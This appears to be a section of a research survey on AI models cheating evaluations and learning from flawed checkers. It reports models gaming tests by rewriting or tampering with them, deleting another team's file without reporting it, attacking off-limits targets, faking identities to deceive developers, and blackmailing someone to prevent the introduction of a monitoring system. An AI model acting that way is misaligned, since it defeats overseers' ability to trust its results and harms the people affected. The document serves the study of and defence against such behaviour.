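
In AISI's cybersecurity tests, a model has to find a "flag", a string hidden inside a simulated computer system. The flag would be very hard to guess, so a correct answer is a good certificate that the model got hold of it, but doesn't show how. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models in one set of tests tried shortcuts or actions that the rules prohibited, and GPT-5.4 cheated at a rate of 14.1 per cent. AISI's *Cheating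 behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. It warns that cheating can make a model appear to have an ability it lacks, and that the same behaviour may cause harm in real use.

Some of the conduct is much more serious than taking shortcuts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked off-limits targets during a simulated cybersecurity evaluation, and did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. It also created fake identities and used them to deceive developers. AISI had turned off the classifiers that normally block such activity, so the results show what the model attempts and may overstate what would succeed in ordinary use.

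A flag that a model obtained through such attacks would be as valid as any other. Even without a hidden goal, a model that cares only about completing the task has a reason to break any rule that the checker doesn't test.

Certificates could also cover the model's conduct if every action needed a proof, as in Koomullil's scheme, but they would only protect against harms the policy anticipates.

### Learning from flawed checks

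Developers also use checkers to train models, so a checker can affect a model's goals as well as test its answers. A sound checker rewards only correct answers, so a model whose goal is to solve the problem gets the same reward as one whose goal is to satisfy the checker, and training favours neither. If the checker has a flaw, the second model can get more reward.

Such flaws are common. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 collections of training tasks during a single training run. One widely available set of programming tasks returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another contained the correct solution in the project's version history.

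Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, compared an exact check with one that the model can tamper with. The task is an arithmetic game. Given the numbers 3, 5 and 7 and the target 22, the model has to combine all three numbers into an expression that equals 22, such as 3 × 5 + 7. The model writes its expression in one file and the test is in a second file, but the model can edit both. It can change the target to 15 and write 3 + 5 + 7, or replace the test with code that always reports success. The researchers rewarded anything that passed the test in the second file. They also ran an exact check of the original problem, which did not affect the reward.

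The researchers trained eight small open models this way, and two learned to cheat. They then had the others imitate some 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before the same training. About 1.2 per cent of those solutions were cheats that had passed the test. Several of the models that had been honest now learned to cheat, and by the end one cheated in over 96 per cent of cases.

The cheating carried over to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. For the worst affected model, the share of passing solutions that cheated rose from 4 to 41 per cent, as judged by another AI model. Here the models wrote the expected answers to the visible test cases into their code instead of rewriting the test, so they had apparently learned a general readiness to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues write that "no hidden agenda is required" for this kind of cheating, and they did not test whether it leads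 to deliberate deception.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for wider effects by comparing two copies of a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family, trained on the same programming tasks. One copy's grader didn't notice when the model changed the tests, and by the end of training that copy tried to cheat about 80 per cent of the time. The other copy had a stricter grader and almost never cheated. Neither gave malicious answers to general questions, but the cheating copy was more likely to answer confidently when it lacked the tools to find the answer, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its objective.

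In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found more serious misconduct. They trained Llama 3.3 on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which the model could pass by cheating, for instance by ending the program before the tests ran. They then gave it opportunities to frame a human colleague for a violation and to blackmail someone to prevent the introduction of a monitoring system. Models that had learned to cheat scored higher on a combined measure of such misconduct, while models trained on a patched version of the same problems did not. The training prompt hinted at the loopholes, which made cheating easier to learn than it would normally be.

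The two results conflict less than they seem to. In both experiments, misconduct spread to situations where the model could gain from it. Wang and colleagues found no malice, but they tested for it with questions such as what the model would do as ruler of the world.

How the training prompt described cheating also mattered. When Jose and Stastny added a line saying that exploiting the tests was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but its score for other misconduct was about as low as that of models that had never learned to cheat. Another team, working with other models, found no measurable benefit. Jose and Stastny then tried to teach the same lesson before training on the flawed tests, using about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating in training as harmless. The model seemed to accept this when questioned, but after training on the tests it behaved worse than a model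 that had never seen the documents. Its stated view of cheating therefore did not reliably predict how training would affect it.

Models can pick up cheating without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When given a new problem and shown no colleagues' work, 70 per cent of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. Rejecting a cheat did not stop it from spreading, since 34 per cent of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. A sound checker keeps false solutions from the user, but other agents can still copy the cheating method if they can see it.

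### Repairing the checks

Developers can look for flaws in a checker before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends testing the checker on many altered answers and comparing its decisions with those of a stricter version. This easily exposes flaws such as accepting the first number in a response. Khalifa and colleagues also removed the cheating solutions from the material that their most susceptible model imitated. Cheating then stayed close to zero, and the model solved more problems without cheating than with any other remedy they tried.

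There may also be early signs that the cheating has begun to spread. In a version of GPT-4o trained on examples of cheating, Wang and colleagues found increased activity in a sparse autoencoder feature they call the "toxic persona", although the model's answers to general questions still looked harmless. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes another signal, measured on coding tasks, that rose about 45 training steps before the model began to give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Such a warning might give a developer time to stop training and fix the checker.

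### When behaviour depends on the grader

A study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, suggests that repairing the checks will not be enough. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, measured how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards:

1. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards one style of code and OpenAI's leadership wants another.
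2. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each used the first style.

If the first copy uses that style 80 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. Højmark and colleagues applied the method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a training run without safety training. The gap grew during training, while the corresponding gaps between other authorities, such as users and the leadership, stayed small. Separately, a researcher asked a late version for a random odd number. The prompt also contained a stray note about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

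In another test, the model could complete its task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. Apollo Research reports that a late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 9 per cent when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. So the late version would look fairly honest if it were tested only with documents describing a grader that rewarded honesty.

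Højmark and colleagues note that even with a perfect grader, such a model could behave badly where nobody grades it. A sound checker has the same limit, because it can reward correct answers in training but doesn't control how the model behaves elsewhere. The experiment followed a whole training run, so it doesn't show that flawed checks caused the trend. It also doesn't show that these models have long-term plans. A forum post, *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, argues that current models probably try to please the grader for its own sake.

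Released models differ widely in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file another team was using and did not report it. The rate of cheating was 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 per cent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) also lists 4.1 per cent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide (1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Opus 5.5), so the order of the best models is uncertain.

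These rates show that a model can be very capable without cheating often, but not why a model with a low rate behaves well. It may have no inclination to cheat, or it may recognise the test and expect the grader to disapprove of cheating.

The table compares what certificates and inspection can do about false answers and about the problems that remain when every accepted answer is correct.

| Problem | Certificates | Looking inside the model |
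|---|---|---|
| False answers | Prevent them, with a proven limit on the error, if the checker and the specification are right | Might expose a deliberate lie but could miss an honest mistake; the evidence is measured success rates |
| Favouring one valid answer | Prevent it only if the specification leaves a single answer; a long record may reveal a pattern | Might find the preference; three of four teams found the objective that Anthropic had planted, but they also had the training data |
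| Withholding a certificate | Cannot detect it; other provers or paired test problems might | Might detect it; *Telling FIBS* reports success with probes for sabotage |
| Misconduct outside the task | Prevent it only if every action needs a certificate and the policy covers the harm; Koomullil's scheme blocked 67% of unsafe actions | Can test whether good conduct depends on recognising a test, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
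| Misconduct learned from flawed checks | Sound checks remove the reward for cheating; Jose and Stastny saw no spread after patching theirs | Might give early warning; Wang and colleagues found a suspicious feature in a cheating model whose general answers looked harmless |
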